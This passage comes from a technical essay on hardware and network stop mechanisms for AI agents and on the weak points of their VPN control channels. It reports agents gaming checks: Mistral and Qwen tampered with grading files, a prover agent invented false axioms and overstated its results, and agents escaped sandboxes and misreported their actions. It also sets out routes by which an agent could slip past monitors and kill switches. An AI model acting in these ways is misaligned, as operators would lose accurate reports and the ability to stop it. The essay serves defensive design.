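The Redpanda data plane, whose gateway keeps the model provider's key away from the agent, applies the same method to the agent's other tools. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* demonstrates this with three agents that manage clients' investments: one looks for news, one recommends trades and one places orders. Each has credentials only for the message channels it needs, so the agent that looks for news can't place an order. When an agent requests a client's portfolio, the gateway specifies the client, so the agent can't request another client's portfolio. A limit of ten trades an hour would be enforced by a counter in the gateway instead of an instruction in the agent's prompt, and setting the limit to zero would stop the agent from trading.

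Another safeguard in the demonstration looks weaker than the paper suggests. Trades above a certain value wait for a person's approval, and the paper states that an agent cannot avoid this by misreporting the value. But the infrastructure compares the agent's own estimate of the value with the threshold, so the safeguard depends on information from the agent it is meant to control. If the estimate is too low, the trade goes ahead without approval unless something later checks the estimate against the actual order.

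Employees of Redpanda, which makes the product, wrote the paper. It reports no measurements of how well the product resists attack or how much it slows an agent down. The paper also assumes that the platform is sound, its administrators are trustworthy and the policies are correct.

A gate that allows some actions and refuses others has to work out what each action does. *Governed Individuation*, by university researchers in China, addresses this problem for agents that continue to learn. The learned parts may propose any action, but they can't write to the operator's mandate, the ceiling on the agent's authority, the store of operator signatures or the gate's code. If this condition holds, then over n checks

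P(some action exceeds the ceiling) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

Here δ_A(n) is the chance that the gate misjudges at least one action, δ_impl is the chance that something bypasses the gate or exploits a fault in its implementation, and δ_hash is the chance that someone substitutes a different policy with the same cryptographic digest. The formula does not depend on what the agent has learned. An agent that is badly mistaken about what is allowed may waste time on actions that the gate refuses, but it gains no authority by trying them.

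To test the gate, the researchers gave two small language models, Mistral and Qwen, faulty programs to repair and told them repeatedly that their repairs were still failing. Without the gate, Mistral tried to change the files used to grade its work in 27% of runs, and Qwen did so in 31%. On each model's worst task, this happened in all twelve runs. With the gate, none of the changes went through.

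The researchers also made 32 attempts to get a disguised forbidden action past the gate. A filter that checked the action's name let 75% through. A version that worked out which file the action would really affect let 25% through, and one that also monitored which files the program opened as it ran blocked them all. The test was restricted to forbidden actions that involved files. For agents that can run arbitrary programs, predicting an action's effects is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can do it in every case.

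A stop command largely avoids this difficulty. A gate that refuses every action doesn't have to evaluate any of them, so δ_A(n) falls to zero. The remaining risk is mostly δ_impl, the chance that the gate can be bypassed or has a fault. *Governed Individuation* gives no figure for δ_impl.

Dobrin and Chmiel tested a stop of this kind. Their Unfireable Safety Kernel is a separate Rust program that must authorise an action before it happens. Requests pass through checkpoints at the web server, in the application, at each tool and in the library that contacts the kernel. Any checkpoint can block a request, and if the kernel fails to answer, the action does not go ahead. The kernel never holds the operator's signing key, so an attacker who took over the kernel could not forge the operator's approval on a record.

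The controlled system was a program that proposes and applies changes to its own components. Dobrin and Chmiel built an adversary to drive it and try to rewrite the parts that keep it safe. In 1,000 attempted changes, the kernel allowed the 296 harmless ones and refused all 704 that targeted the safety-critical core. After the operator's kill switch reduced the permitted autonomy to zero, the kernel refused a further 300 changes, 91 of them harmless. A separate series of 6,240 requests, including forged and replayed approvals, also produced no bypass.

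These are good results against attacks the designers thought of. Dobrin and Chmiel's company, ARYA Labs, developed both the kernel and the system it controlled, and no outside team had yet tried to break in. The tests also assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or change the environment of the program that holds the policy. Protecting the keys and configuration is a large and difficult part of a real operator's job, and the tests did not cover it.

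The two machine-checked proofs are narrow in scope. One concerns an abstract model of how the checks combine. The other covers code that actually runs, but only the decision of the circuit breaker, the part of the calling library that holds requests back after the kernel has failed to respond. That decision has 12 possible cases, determined by which of three states the breaker is in, whether a waiting period is over, and whether a trial request is under way. The code that signs approvals and evaluates the policy has tests but no proof, and tests can miss problems. After the company rewrote the kernel from Python to Rust, a daily check of the live system found nine discrepancies that earlier sampled tests had missed.

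Gates can slow ordinary use. When the kernel handled 20 requests at a time, one in a hundred took about half a second or longer. Some designs also prevent useful work. CaMeL takes the agent's course of action from the trusted request so that untrusted data can't change it. It solved 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026). A gate used only to stop the agent should lose fewer tasks, because it lets every action through until the command arrives.

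### Can a gate be unbreakable?

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that, on its premises, no AI can break the mechanism it describes, even one with infinite intelligence and the worst possible intentions. In its example of a self-driving car, the AI sends its commands to a rule enforcement module on a separate controller, and only this module can operate the steering, motor and brakes. If a command violates a rule, the module replaces it with a permitted one or does nothing. A security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, ensures that the controller loads only software that the responsible people have signed. Their signing keys never leave the USB devices that store them, and the signing computers stay offline.

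The proof rests on these premises:

- The AI and the system that it controls run on physically separate devices.
- The AI can attack only through software and networks.
- People can write rules that, if fully enforced, prevent the system from endangering society.
- Every public key belongs to exactly one private key.
- Checking a signature with the public key recovers exactly the data that the signer signed.
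- Two different inputs never have the same hash, a short digest that stands in for a file when someone signs it.

It also assumes that the module and the signing software do exactly what their specifications require. The premises about keys, signatures and hashes imply that the controller has loaded the module and the rules that people signed. By assumption, the module applies the rules correctly and the rules make every command acceptable, so every command that reaches the car is acceptable. The conclusion follows, but the assumptions already contain most of it. The cryptography adds a guarantee that nobody can replace the module or the rules without a valid signature.

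A real deployment can meet the cryptographic premises well enough, although two of them are false if taken literally. One fails because every hash function with a fixed output length gives some different inputs the same hash, though nobody knows how to find such a pair for a good hash function. The other fails because with Ed25519 and ECDSA, two of the signature methods that Wang and colleagues recommend, a check returns only "valid" or "invalid" and recovers no data. Using the standard definitions would repair the argument.

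"Infinite intelligence" is harder to accommodate. Wang and colleagues calculate that guessing a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years, even if eight billion people each contributed a powerful computer. But the best known attack on an elliptic-curve signature key of that length needs only about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take the same computers about 3.5 billion years. That is still out of reach for any attacker today, though a large enough quantum computer would be far quicker. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers have no faster method, and an adversary that always finds the best attack would find one if it exists.

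The assumption of flawless software is the least realistic. Wang and colleagues assume an adversary that knows every vulnerability in the system, yet their prototype controller runs Linux, whose kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. The security chip can confirm that the controller has loaded the right version of Linux, but not that this version is free of exploitable faults. Anderson objected to GCOS III because nobody could analyse so large a monitor, and this objection applies even more strongly to Linux. Wang and colleagues also suggest building the module with the cryptographic library OpenSSL, which Dobrin and Chmiel ban from their kernel in favour of a library in a language that prevents many memory errors.

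Their experiments are too limited to settle the matter. The language model GPT-4o-mini planned routes across small grid maps and succeeded 90% of the time on 3 × 3 maps, 70% on 5 × 5 and 10% on 7 × 7. When the module rejected illegal moves and asked for new ones, the model succeeded every time. In other trials, the controller refused to load altered copies of the module and the rules, and the operating system denied another program access to the car's controls. The parts therefore worked as intended, but none of the trials tested them against a capable AI trying to get around them. Wang, the lead author, also works for Sursen Corp.

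The premise about rules is much easier to satisfy for a stop command than for driving a car. The purchasing agent's gate needs only one rule, to let nothing through after a STOP, and it is usually acceptable for the agent to do nothing. A car at speed needs a rule for stopping safely.

It is also fairly plausible that the purchasing agent can attack only through software and networks, since it has no body. But it writes emails, and a convincing one might persuade the person with the signing key to approve a bad rule. The controller would then accept the rule because the signature would be genuine.

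The remaining requirement is that the devices be physically separate. A company that puts the gate on the agent's own server does not meet it, however carefully the company sets up accounts and permissions. The controller in the original arrangement meets the requirement if it runs on its own hardware.

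## What does it add to put the far end in separate hardware?

Administrator rights on the rented server would not give the purchasing agent access to a controller on a separate machine, because those rights apply only to what the server's operating system manages.

Security engineers use the term "trust domain" for a set of hardware and software that shares one level of privilege, so that an attacker who takes over one part gets the rest. A controller in its own trust domain has these things to itself:

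- A processor, so that the agent's code never runs on the same circuits as the code that checks commands.
- Memory for the keys, the program and the rules, which the server has no means of writing to.
- A power supply, so that the controller keeps working when the server crashes, and can cut the server's power without cutting its own.
- A network port where the operator's tunnel ends, so that STOP doesn't pass through an operating system that the agent may control.

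The controller still needs some connection to the server to stop anything. A relay on the power cable is about the safest, because the server can't send data back through it. A controller that inspects the server's traffic or memory has to process data that the agent may have written, and a bug in the code that processes it could let the agent compromise the controller.

### A network processor on the path to the model

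In September 2026, NVIDIA launched a platform that applies this separation to agents. NVIDIA's launch post (2026) cites reports from several AI laboratories that agents had broken out of their test environments and that some had misreported what they did. The platform has two layers. OpenShell is open-source software that runs on the same processor as the agent. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU), which is roughly a network card with its own computer. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Sentry is optional. A company that installs only OpenShell has a software gate on the agent's own machine.

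NVIDIA (2026) describes OpenShell's four parts in a later post. A sandbox restricts the agent's files and processes. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks each outgoing request and controls access to credentials. A gateway manages the sandboxes and their policies, and a policy prover uses formal verification to check that a policy's permissions stay within a ceiling set by the organisation. The proof doesn't cover the supervisor's code or the operating system under it, and Sentry is there in case those fail.

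Sentry's strength is its position between the agent and its model. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) explains that the agent runs on an ordinary processor, the model runs elsewhere, and BlueField-4 sits on the only path between them. The agent needs its model for every new decision, so although it might find another route to a website, it can't decide what to do there without the model.

Traffic on this path goes through a proxy called DOCA Tower, which inspects it in both directions. The proxy is transparent, so the agent's software needn't be set up to use it. According to a summary on the same page, which NVIDIA's Nemotron model wrote, Tower also terminates TLS. The agent's computer then completes its handshake with Tower, which decrypts the request, checks it and forwards it over a second connection. This is much like a man-in-the-middle attack, except that the computer's owner permits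 it, normally by configuring the computer to accept the proxy's certificate.

Tower checks requests against rules written for Open Policy Agent, an open-source rules engine unrelated to AI agents. For example, a rule might refuse requests from any container (a program packaged with the files it needs) whose hash is not on an approved list. Such a rule is a fixed component, and a rule that refuses every request would serve as a stop.

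Sentry uses a second tool, DOCA Argus, to find out what is running on the server. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* explains that Argus inspects selected parts of the server's memory at the hardware level while the server is running. It reads only kernel structures, which are the operating system's records of things such as running processes. Sentry can then compare a request with the state of the program that sent it. The agent can't switch Argus off, but the records are in the server's memory, so an agent that had taken over the operating system might be able to falsify them.

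Sentry also uses specialised AI models to classify the agent's communications and look for signs that its behaviour has drifted from its purpose. They can run inline, where a message waits for the verdict, or in parallel with the traffic. Separate hardware keeps the agent from altering these models, but the agent still writes the text they judge and may write something they misclassify. The models are therefore better suited to raising an alarm than to stopping the agent.

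The operator also needs a way to reach the DPU. NVIDIA says that in Astra, a related system, administrators set network policies through an out-of-band port on BlueField-4. An operator's tunnel could end at such a port.

NVIDIA claims that Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds. Mascellino and Pogorelec (2026), in *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*, both attribute the figure to the company, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published an independent test. The figure also seems to leave out the slowest part, which is detecting a violation. In NVIDIA's description, the quarantine comes after detection, and detection could take days if the purchasing agent were, for example, placing orders that were each slightly too large. A better guide to how quickly a person could stop an agent is NVIDIA's claim, reported by Pogorelec,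 that a product from the software company ServiceNow lets a business revoke an agent's access across software and hardware "within seconds".

Sentry's protection lasts only while attackers stay out of the DPU, which is a substantial computer. Tetrate's *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField-3* reports speed tests of Envoy, the open-source proxy on which NVIDIA built Tower. The tests used the previous generation of DPU, which had 16 processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory and ran Ubuntu Linux. If BlueField-4 runs a similar amount of software, Sentry is far too large for anyone to analyse in full, as Anderson requires. It is also an attractive target, because whoever took over Tower could read the agent's decrypted traffic and decide whether the agent keeps running.

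### A switch inside the GPU

A receiver can be much smaller if it only has to recognise one command. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton University senior thesis, puts such a receiver on the GPU, the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. A trusted monitor outside the system sends a 64-byte trigger. A circuit on the chip checks the trigger and then disables or slows the GPU's computation. The circuit has no software interface, so a program on the GPU cannot configure it or switch it off.

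The circuit watches data on its way to the GPU's memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the model can observe. It authenticates a trigger with the cipher ChaCha20-Poly1305 and a secret key stored on the chip. A counter lets it reject a trigger that it has already accepted. The whole check takes about 1,376 clock cycles. At a billion cycles per second, this is

1,376 / 10⁹ s ≈ 1.4 microseconds

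At that speed, the circuit could check about 727,000 forgeries a second, or 2.3 × 10¹³ a year. A 64-byte trigger is at most four blocks of 16 bytes long, so the limit that Günther and colleagues give for this cipher puts the chance that one of a year's forgeries succeeds at no more than

2.3 × 10¹³ × (4 + 1) / 2¹⁰³ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

The cryptographic circuit takes up less than one millionth of the GPU's area. On a large chip of 800 square millimetres, it would fit in a square with sides of 0.03 millimetres. Engineers could come much closer to fully analysing a circuit this small than they could with a DPU.

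Forzani tested the design in RTL (register-transfer level), a circuit description detailed enough to simulate and, with further work, to manufacture. The tests used two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, which are far simpler than the chips that run commercial models. They confirmed that the circuit authenticates triggers, rejects replays and switches as intended. Forzani did not have a chip made, so the tests do not show how well a finished chip would resist someone trying to extract its key in a laboratory.

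ChaCha20-Poly1305 uses the same secret key to create a message and to check it, so anyone who extracted the key from the chip could produce valid triggers for that chip and every other chip with the same key. The operator's certificate in TLS doesn't carry this risk, because the controller needs only the operator's public key to check a signature.

Delivery is another weak point. The circuit can't detect the trigger until it appears in the GPU's memory traffic. If the trigger passes through the server on its way there, an agent that controls the server may be able to block it, even though the agent can't forge one. The channel would then still be in-band, although the receiver is out of the agent's reach.

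The switch also works as a toggle. If this means each valid trigger reverses the last, an operator who isn't sure the first STOP arrived can't safely send another. The replay counter wouldn't block the second trigger, because it would be genuine and new.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), also from Princeton, evaluates ten ways to slow down a GPU through its memory system. Slowing the GPU corresponds to an operator's command to restrict an agent. Four of the methods were highly effective: reducing the size of the L2 cache, increasing its delay, reducing its bandwidth, and limiting how often programs can use another fast memory.

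*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that needs a valid licence to work, so it stops when it lacks a licence rather than when it receives a shutdown signal. The chip checks licences with public-key cryptography, so it doesn't need to store a secret that could create them, and it uses a fresh random number to prevent replay. If licences expire after a set time, an attacker who blocks messages can't keep the chip running, because it won't receive a new licence.

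The same paper proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks on each chip, so that an attacker would have to bypass every block without damaging the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100 chip. That share is small but thousands of times larger than Forzani's upper limit. Any such switch also gives whoever holds its keys power over the chip, which is a common objection to building one in.

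### A labelled host and a disconnected cable

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes special hardware and software to contain AI models that could threaten humanity. Guillotine is a hypervisor, a layer that runs other software in isolation and controls what it can reach. Nobody has built it, but two of its features are relevant to a control path.

When a Guillotine host connects to another computer over TLS, it presents a certificate with a field that identifies it as a Guillotine hypervisor. An AI regulator would issue and sign these certificates. The other computer can then identify connections from potentially dangerous models and handle them more cautiously. Guillotine hosts also refuse connections from one another, so that contained models can't work together to improve themselves.

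Guillotine's certificate identifies the system under control, whereas the one in the operator's tunnel identifies the person in control. Its benefit depends on outsiders checking it. Most websites don't request a client's certificate, so their owners would have to change their servers before it could warn them. A model that had escaped to an ordinary computer would not carry the certificate.

The other feature is physical disconnection, for use if the barriers in software and silicon fail. Administrators at a console that the model can't reach can power down all the processors and use electromechanical switches to disconnect the network and power cables. This step is reversible, but a more drastic one damages the cables, so somebody has to replace them by hand before the model can run again.

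A software fault can't send data across an unplugged cable, so physical disconnection works even if the code on the model's side is faulty. The switch must still work after years of disuse, and Mickens and colleagues want regulators to inspect such mechanisms in person. Disconnection also requires access to the building. The company with the purchasing agent rents its server, so only the hosting provider could install such a switch.

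### Management controllers in ordinary servers

Sentry is new and the other two designs exist only on paper, so they offer little evidence of how separate controllers fare against real attackers. There is much more from baseboard management controllers (BMCs), which most data-centre servers have. A BMC is a small computer on the server's main circuit board, with its own processor, memory and firmware, and usually its own network port. It runs on standby power even when the server is off. Administrators can use it remotely to switch the server on or off, view its screen or reinstall its operating system. A BMC is close to the controller that this kind of control path needs, because it contains no learned model and can cut power to the server an agent runs on.

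In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server manufacturers. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, received the maximum severity score of 10 and let an attacker bypass the controller's login. According to Eclypsium, the attacker could then control the server remotely, install malicious software, tamper with the firmware, or trap the server in a loop of restarts that its owner couldn't stop.

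Attackers could exploit the flaw over the network or from the server itself, through an internal link between its operating system and the BMC. The second route is the worrying one for an agent's operator, because an agent that had taken over the server could then have taken over the BMC, even though the BMC had its own processor, memory and power. The flaw was in ordinary authentication code, so separating the hardware did not protect against it.

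On 25 June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and gave federal agencies until 16 July to deal with it. Eclypsium described it as the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. The entry doesn't show how many attacks there were or who carried them out.

AMI had released a fix in March, but each server manufacturer has to build such a fix into its own version of the firmware before customers can install it, and installing it takes the server out of service for a while. So a company that patches its servers' operating systems every week can still have old firmware in the controllers that can switch those servers off.

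The US National Security Agency and CISA had warned about this neglect in joint guidance in June 2023. They advised organisations to do the following:

- Change the default passwords and give each administrator a separate account.
- Put BMCs on an isolated part of the network and restrict who can connect to it.
- Check regularly for firmware updates and install them.
- Monitor the firmware for unexpected changes.
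- Secure a BMC even if nobody uses it, because someone may activate it one day.

A tunnel is one way to follow the advice on isolation. If a BMC accepts connections only from a VPN gateway, an outsider has to get through the gateway before exploiting any flaw in the BMC's login. The agent is already on the server, so it can skip the gateway and try the internal link to the BMC. Keeping the agent out requires fixing the flaw or closing that link.

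### The change in the attack surface

The benefit of separation depends on how hard it is to get from the server to the controller. Let H be the event that the agent takes over the server, C the event that it then takes over the controller from there, and N the event that somebody takes over the controller across the network. With a gate on the agent's own server, the chance of losing the stop function to an attack is at least P(H). With a separate controller,

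P(loss) ≤ P(H) × P(C | H) + P(N)

If, for illustration, P(H) is 10%, P(C | H) is 5% and P(N) is 1%, separation cuts the risk from at least 10% to at most 1.5%. But if the controller has an unpatched flaw that the agent can exploit from the server, P(C | H) could be close to 100%. The upper bound then rises to about 11%, and the company may have gained nothing from the extra machine.

The table compares the two arrangements by what could disable the stop function.

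| Event | Gate on the agent's own server | Controller in separate hardware |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains administrator rights on the server | Disables the gate | Not enough by itself |
| An attacker exploits a fault in the server's operating system | Disables the gate | Not enough by itself |
| The server crashes or loses power | The gate goes down with the server | The controller keeps running |
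| The agent exploits a fault in code that reads its data | Possible | Possible if the controller inspects traffic or memory |
| An attacker exploits a fault in the controller's login or firmware | No such component | Possible, as with MegaRAC |
| A supplier delivers a faulty or malicious update | Possible through the server's software | Possible through the controller's firmware |
| A thief uses the operator's key | Possible | Possible |

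The attack surface a controller adds depends largely on what it has to do. A power relay or Forzani's circuit gives an attacker very little to exploit, but it can only stop or slow the whole machine. Sentry can refuse one request and allow the next, but to do so it needs an operating system, a proxy, and access to everything the agent sends.

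## How can the tunnel itself fail?

A controller on its own hardware still depends on the tunnel that brings it commands. The guarantees of TLS and OpenVPN hold only if the code is sound, the configuration is right, the keys are secret and the mathematical problems behind the cryptography are as hard to solve as people believe. Any one of these conditions can fail on its own. A programming mistake can crash the controller's endpoint. A wrong route on the operator's laptop can send STOP outside a working tunnel. Someone who steals the operator's key can impersonate the operator even if the code is sound, and someone who found a fast way to compute private keys from public ones could do the same without stealing a key.

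### The audit of OpenVPN 2.7

OpenVPN (2026) published an audit of version 2.7 that Germany's Sovereign Technology Fund had commissioned from Security Research Labs (SRLabs). Four people carried it out between October 2025 and March 2026. They began with the Windows version, the connection to the TLS libraries, and the code that moves packet encryption into the operating system's kernel. Later they added DNS settings, login tokens, and support for hardware keys.

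The auditors listed threats, such as an attacker posing as a client or disrupting a server, and worked out possible attacks for each. Automatic code scanners found only minor problems unrelated to security, so the auditors mostly read the code by hand. They also used fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it large numbers of slightly damaged inputs. Some of the existing fuzzing programs for OpenVPN no longer compiled, and none covered packet or option processing, so SRLabs wrote three new ones. Finally, the auditors used a set of language models to search the code for anything they had missed.

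The audit produced 18 findings. The table shows their status in the final report of 23 March 2026.

| Severity | Findings | Mitigated | Acknowledged | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Low | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Informational | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

SRLabs found no attack on the security of the transport itself, which keeps a command secret and unaltered. The open finding was that a flood of packets from senders without any credentials could exhaust a server and make it unavailable. This is a nuisance for a company that uses OpenVPN to protect browsing, but for a stop path it is one of the worst findings on the list, because the attacker only has to keep the operator out for as long as the agent needs.

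One medium-severity finding was that OpenVPN undercounted the data it had decrypted, so it could keep using a key beyond the limits cryptographers recommend. This would hardly matter to a stop path, because an operator who sends a few short commands a day will never come near those limits.

The auditors were more worried about complexity. OpenVPN has accumulated many options over the years, and the code that handles them has become hard to follow. The documentation sometimes contradicted the code or itself. OpenVPN is far from meeting Anderson's third requirement, that a monitor be small enough to analyse.

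### A year of disclosed flaws

The audit did not find every flaw. The website stack.watch, which collects public vulnerability records, lists 27 flaws in OpenVPN software from November 2025 to October 2026, and 23 of them appeared after the audit ended. Most of these were in code that already existed during the audit. The table sorts all 27 by their main effect.

| Main effect | Flaws | What it could mean for a stop path |
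|---|---|---|
| Crash or loss of service | 11 | STOP can't get through until somebody restarts the endpoint |
| Disclosure of memory, often with a risk of a crash | 7 | An attacker might learn commands or, at worst, keys |
| Mistaken identity or purpose of a certificate | 3 | A certificate holder could gain a role that belongs to someone else |
| Other faults on Windows | 6 | An attacker might run commands or load settings on the operator's laptop |

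OpenVPN's announcements include examples of both crashes and disclosures. According to the project's report on version 2.7.5, which FreeBSD reproduces, a malformed login token could trigger a crash, and a memory leak could gradually bring a server down. OpenVPN (2025) fixed another crash bug in a test version of 2.7. It allowed any user logged in to a Windows computer to stop the service OpenVPN relies on, and connections then failed until somebody restarted the service or the computer. In version 2.7.2, OpenVPN fixed a disclosure bug, a timing fault in the TLS handshake that could leak packet data from an earlier handshake.

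None of the 27 records describes an outsider with no credentials sending commands as the operator. Many of the flaws require the attacker to have logged in already, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12996* rates one of the memory faults as moderate for this reason. How much protection the login requirement gives depends on who else uses the server. Only a few operators can log in to a VPN server dedicated to the controller, but if the company's staff also use that server, an attack can start from any employee's laptop or from an agent that has its own VPN account.

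Ten of the flaws affect only Windows, so a controller that runs Linux avoids them, though the operator's laptop may not.

### An inverted check

The audit's critical finding was CVE-2025-13086. Over UDP, anyone can send a server a packet with a false return address, and a server that set memory aside for every such packet would soon run out. OpenVPN therefore replies with an HMAC, a keyed hash of the caller's address, the time and other details. Only a caller who gave a real address receives the HMAC and can send it back. The server recomputes it when the answer arrives, so it doesn't need to store anything in the meantime.

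The function that compares the two values returns zero when they match, but OpenVPN's code treated any nonzero result as a match, so it accepted wrong answers. Genuine clients could still connect because the server checks each answer against the values for several time periods, and a correct answer differs from most of them. This may be why nobody noticed the error from version 2.6.0 until OpenVPN (2025) fixed it in 2.6.16.

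The flaw removed a protection against overload. An attacker could make the server open many unfinished sessions, which might shut the operator out. The TLS handshake, which comes after this protection, still worked, so the attacker couldn't log in or read or forge commands. SRLabs still rated the flaw critical, a grade it gives to severe flaws that an attacker could exploit immediately on systems in use.

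### A name read wrongly

CVE-2026-84790 is closer to what an operator would fear because it concerns identity. The controller's program decides what "operator 3" may do, so it has to read the name in the certificate correctly. Programs written in C mark the end of text with a zero byte. Fillinger (2026) explains in *Check for null-bytes in certificate subjects* that OpenVPN mishandled names with such a byte inside them and could accept a certificate under a name that wasn't its holder's. The fix makes OpenVPN reject certificates with a zero byte in the name. Only versions built with the OpenSSL library had the problem.

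A certificate authority that the controller trusts would have to sign such a certificate before an attacker could use it, and Fillinger says that only a malicious or very negligent authority would do so. A company that ran its own authority and chose every name itself was therefore in little danger. The risk was greater for a company that let users choose the names in their certificate requests and signed whatever they sent.

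### Routes around the tunnel

In May 2024, Moratti and Cronce of the security company Leviathan described a problem they called TunnelVision. When a laptop joins a network, such as a hotel's, it receives settings that can include routes, the rules that determine where each packet goes. A VPN also works by adding routes. The operating system uses the more specific route, so if the network's is more specific than the VPN's, the packets leave the laptop without entering the tunnel.

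When this happens, the tunnel is still up, the two ends still exchange keepalive messages, and the VPN program still shows that it is connected. The VPN's cryptography has not failed, but OpenVPN can encrypt only the traffic that the operating system sends to it.

On a control path, a diverted STOP would probably never reach the controller. It might also be readable, because a program that relies on the VPN for secrecy may add no encryption of its own. Worse, someone on the hotel's network might impersonate the controller and report that the agent has stopped. The operator can prevent both eavesdropping and false replies by using TLS between the stop program and the controller, inside the VPN. A diversion could then only block the command.

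A firewall rule that forbids traffic outside the tunnel also keeps the command from leaking, but the laptop then discards the diverted packets, so STOP still doesn't arrive. Such rules are better suited to protecting privacy than to delivering an urgent command. The operator can address the cause by using a laptop that takes no routes from the local network, or a fixed line from the office.

The tunnel can also fail when a certificate expires, because endpoints reject expired certificates. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's equipment took down mobile data for millions of customers of the British operator O2. People use a stop path much less often than a phone network, so an expired certificate could go unnoticed until someone needs to stop an agent.

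### Stolen keys

A thief who has copied the operator's private key passes every check that a tunnel makes, and no update to the software changes that.

Faulty code can leak keys. In 2014, an OpenSSL flaw called Heartbleed let strangers read parts of web servers' memory, which sometimes contained private keys. Server owners who installed the fix were still exposed if someone had already copied their keys, so they also had to replace their certificates. The seven memory disclosures in OpenVPN's recent record deserve the same caution, although there is no mention in the records of anyone obtaining a key.

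A key can also be guessable from the start. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, recall that the Linux distribution Debian changed its version of OpenSSL in a way that left too little randomness in the keys it generated, so outsiders could guess them. The fault was discovered in 2008. The ciphers were sound, and connections worked normally throughout.

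When a key is stolen, its certificate must be revoked, and the controller must receive the revocation. If the controller's list of revoked certificates is a year old, it will accept a key that the company reported stolen last week. So even a controller whose program never changes must allow changes to the list of people who can command it.

### AI and the search for flaws

Stack.watch counts 3 flaws in OpenVPN in 2023, 4 in 2024, 9 in 2025, and 25 in 2026 up to 18 November. Their average severity fell from 8.6 out of 10 in 2025 to 6.0 in 2026. A more thorough search would be expected to find more flaws of lower severity, so the increase does not establish that the code suddenly got worse.

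AI accounts for some of the increase, though the records don't show how much. Fillinger credits a security firm, BreachX, and its AI tool with finding the identity flaw. The SRLabs audit, which used language models, took place in the same period, but four people were also reading the code then. OpenVPN credits multiple researchers with finding each of two memory faults it fixed in version 2.7.5. If several people who report their findings can find the same bug at about the same time, so can someone who doesn't report it.

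TLS libraries also needed many security fixes in 2026. The security company AISLE reported that its AI system had found all twelve of the flaws that OpenSSL fixed in January. *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September the developers of OpenSSL and of wolfSSL, a library for small devices, each patched about a dozen more, some of high severity. A controller that uses OpenVPN with OpenSSL needs patches for both.

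AI systems can now find flaws and also carry out the rest of an attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in, and both models did original security research during the attack. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

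The conditions favoured the attacker because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The result also concerns a whole network, so it doesn't show that a model could break through an up-to-date VPN endpoint from outside. Still, it undermines the old assumption that a small company's controller is safe because no expert would spend months on it. If a model can do that work for a few hundred dollars, many more targets become worth attacking, and one possible attacker is the agent that the controller is meant to stop.

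### Proofs about cryptographic code

AI can also help show that code lacks certain kinds of flaws. The machine-checked proofs about TLS mostly concern the protocol, but Sun and colleagues built CryptoProver, a system that proves properties of the programs people run. For each function that other programs call, a human writes a contract stating what the function must return. An AI agent then writes the intermediate claims and the proofs that connect the code to the contracts, and a separate program, Verus, checks every step. The agent isn't allowed to change the code.

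The CryptoProver agent verified curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve cryptography library used by the messaging app Signal, in 11.4 hours at a cost of $467. An earlier verification had taken three people five months of concentrated work, but the figures aren't directly comparable because CryptoProver started with the contracts, a library of trusted facts, and a plan for the order of the proofs. The system then verified a widely used implementation of the cipher ChaCha20 in 15 minutes for $4.14.

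An early version of CryptoProver shows the risk of letting an AI check its own work. It reported proving 97.1% of the required claims for curve25519-dalek. The researchers checked the result and found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, 10 of which were false, and that another 5 had broken proofs elsewhere. The instructions had forbidden both. The researchers replaced the instructions with automatic checks that reject any new axiom or broken proof, and in a fresh session the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 claims.

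Sun and colleagues are clear about what the finished proofs leave out:

- The cipher's security. The proof establishes that the code computes ChaCha20 as the standard defines it. If somebody found a way to break ChaCha20, the proof would still be valid.
- Timing and other side channels. Code that always gives the right answer can reveal a key through how long it takes or how much power it draws.
- The contracts themselves. If a human wrote the wrong contract, the code provably does the wrong thing.

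The ChaCha20 proof also covers only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions for particular processors. ChaCha20 only encrypts, and the tag that prevents forgery comes from Poly1305, which is separate code.

Some of these gaps can be closed. HACL*, an older verified library, comes with proofs that its memory use is safe and that secret values don't affect which instructions it runs, which rules out the simplest timing leaks. A larger gap remains because any cryptographic library is only part of a VPN. All 27 flaws in OpenVPN's record were outside the cipher arithmetic, in the surrounding code that parses packets, reads names, manages memory and interacts with Windows.

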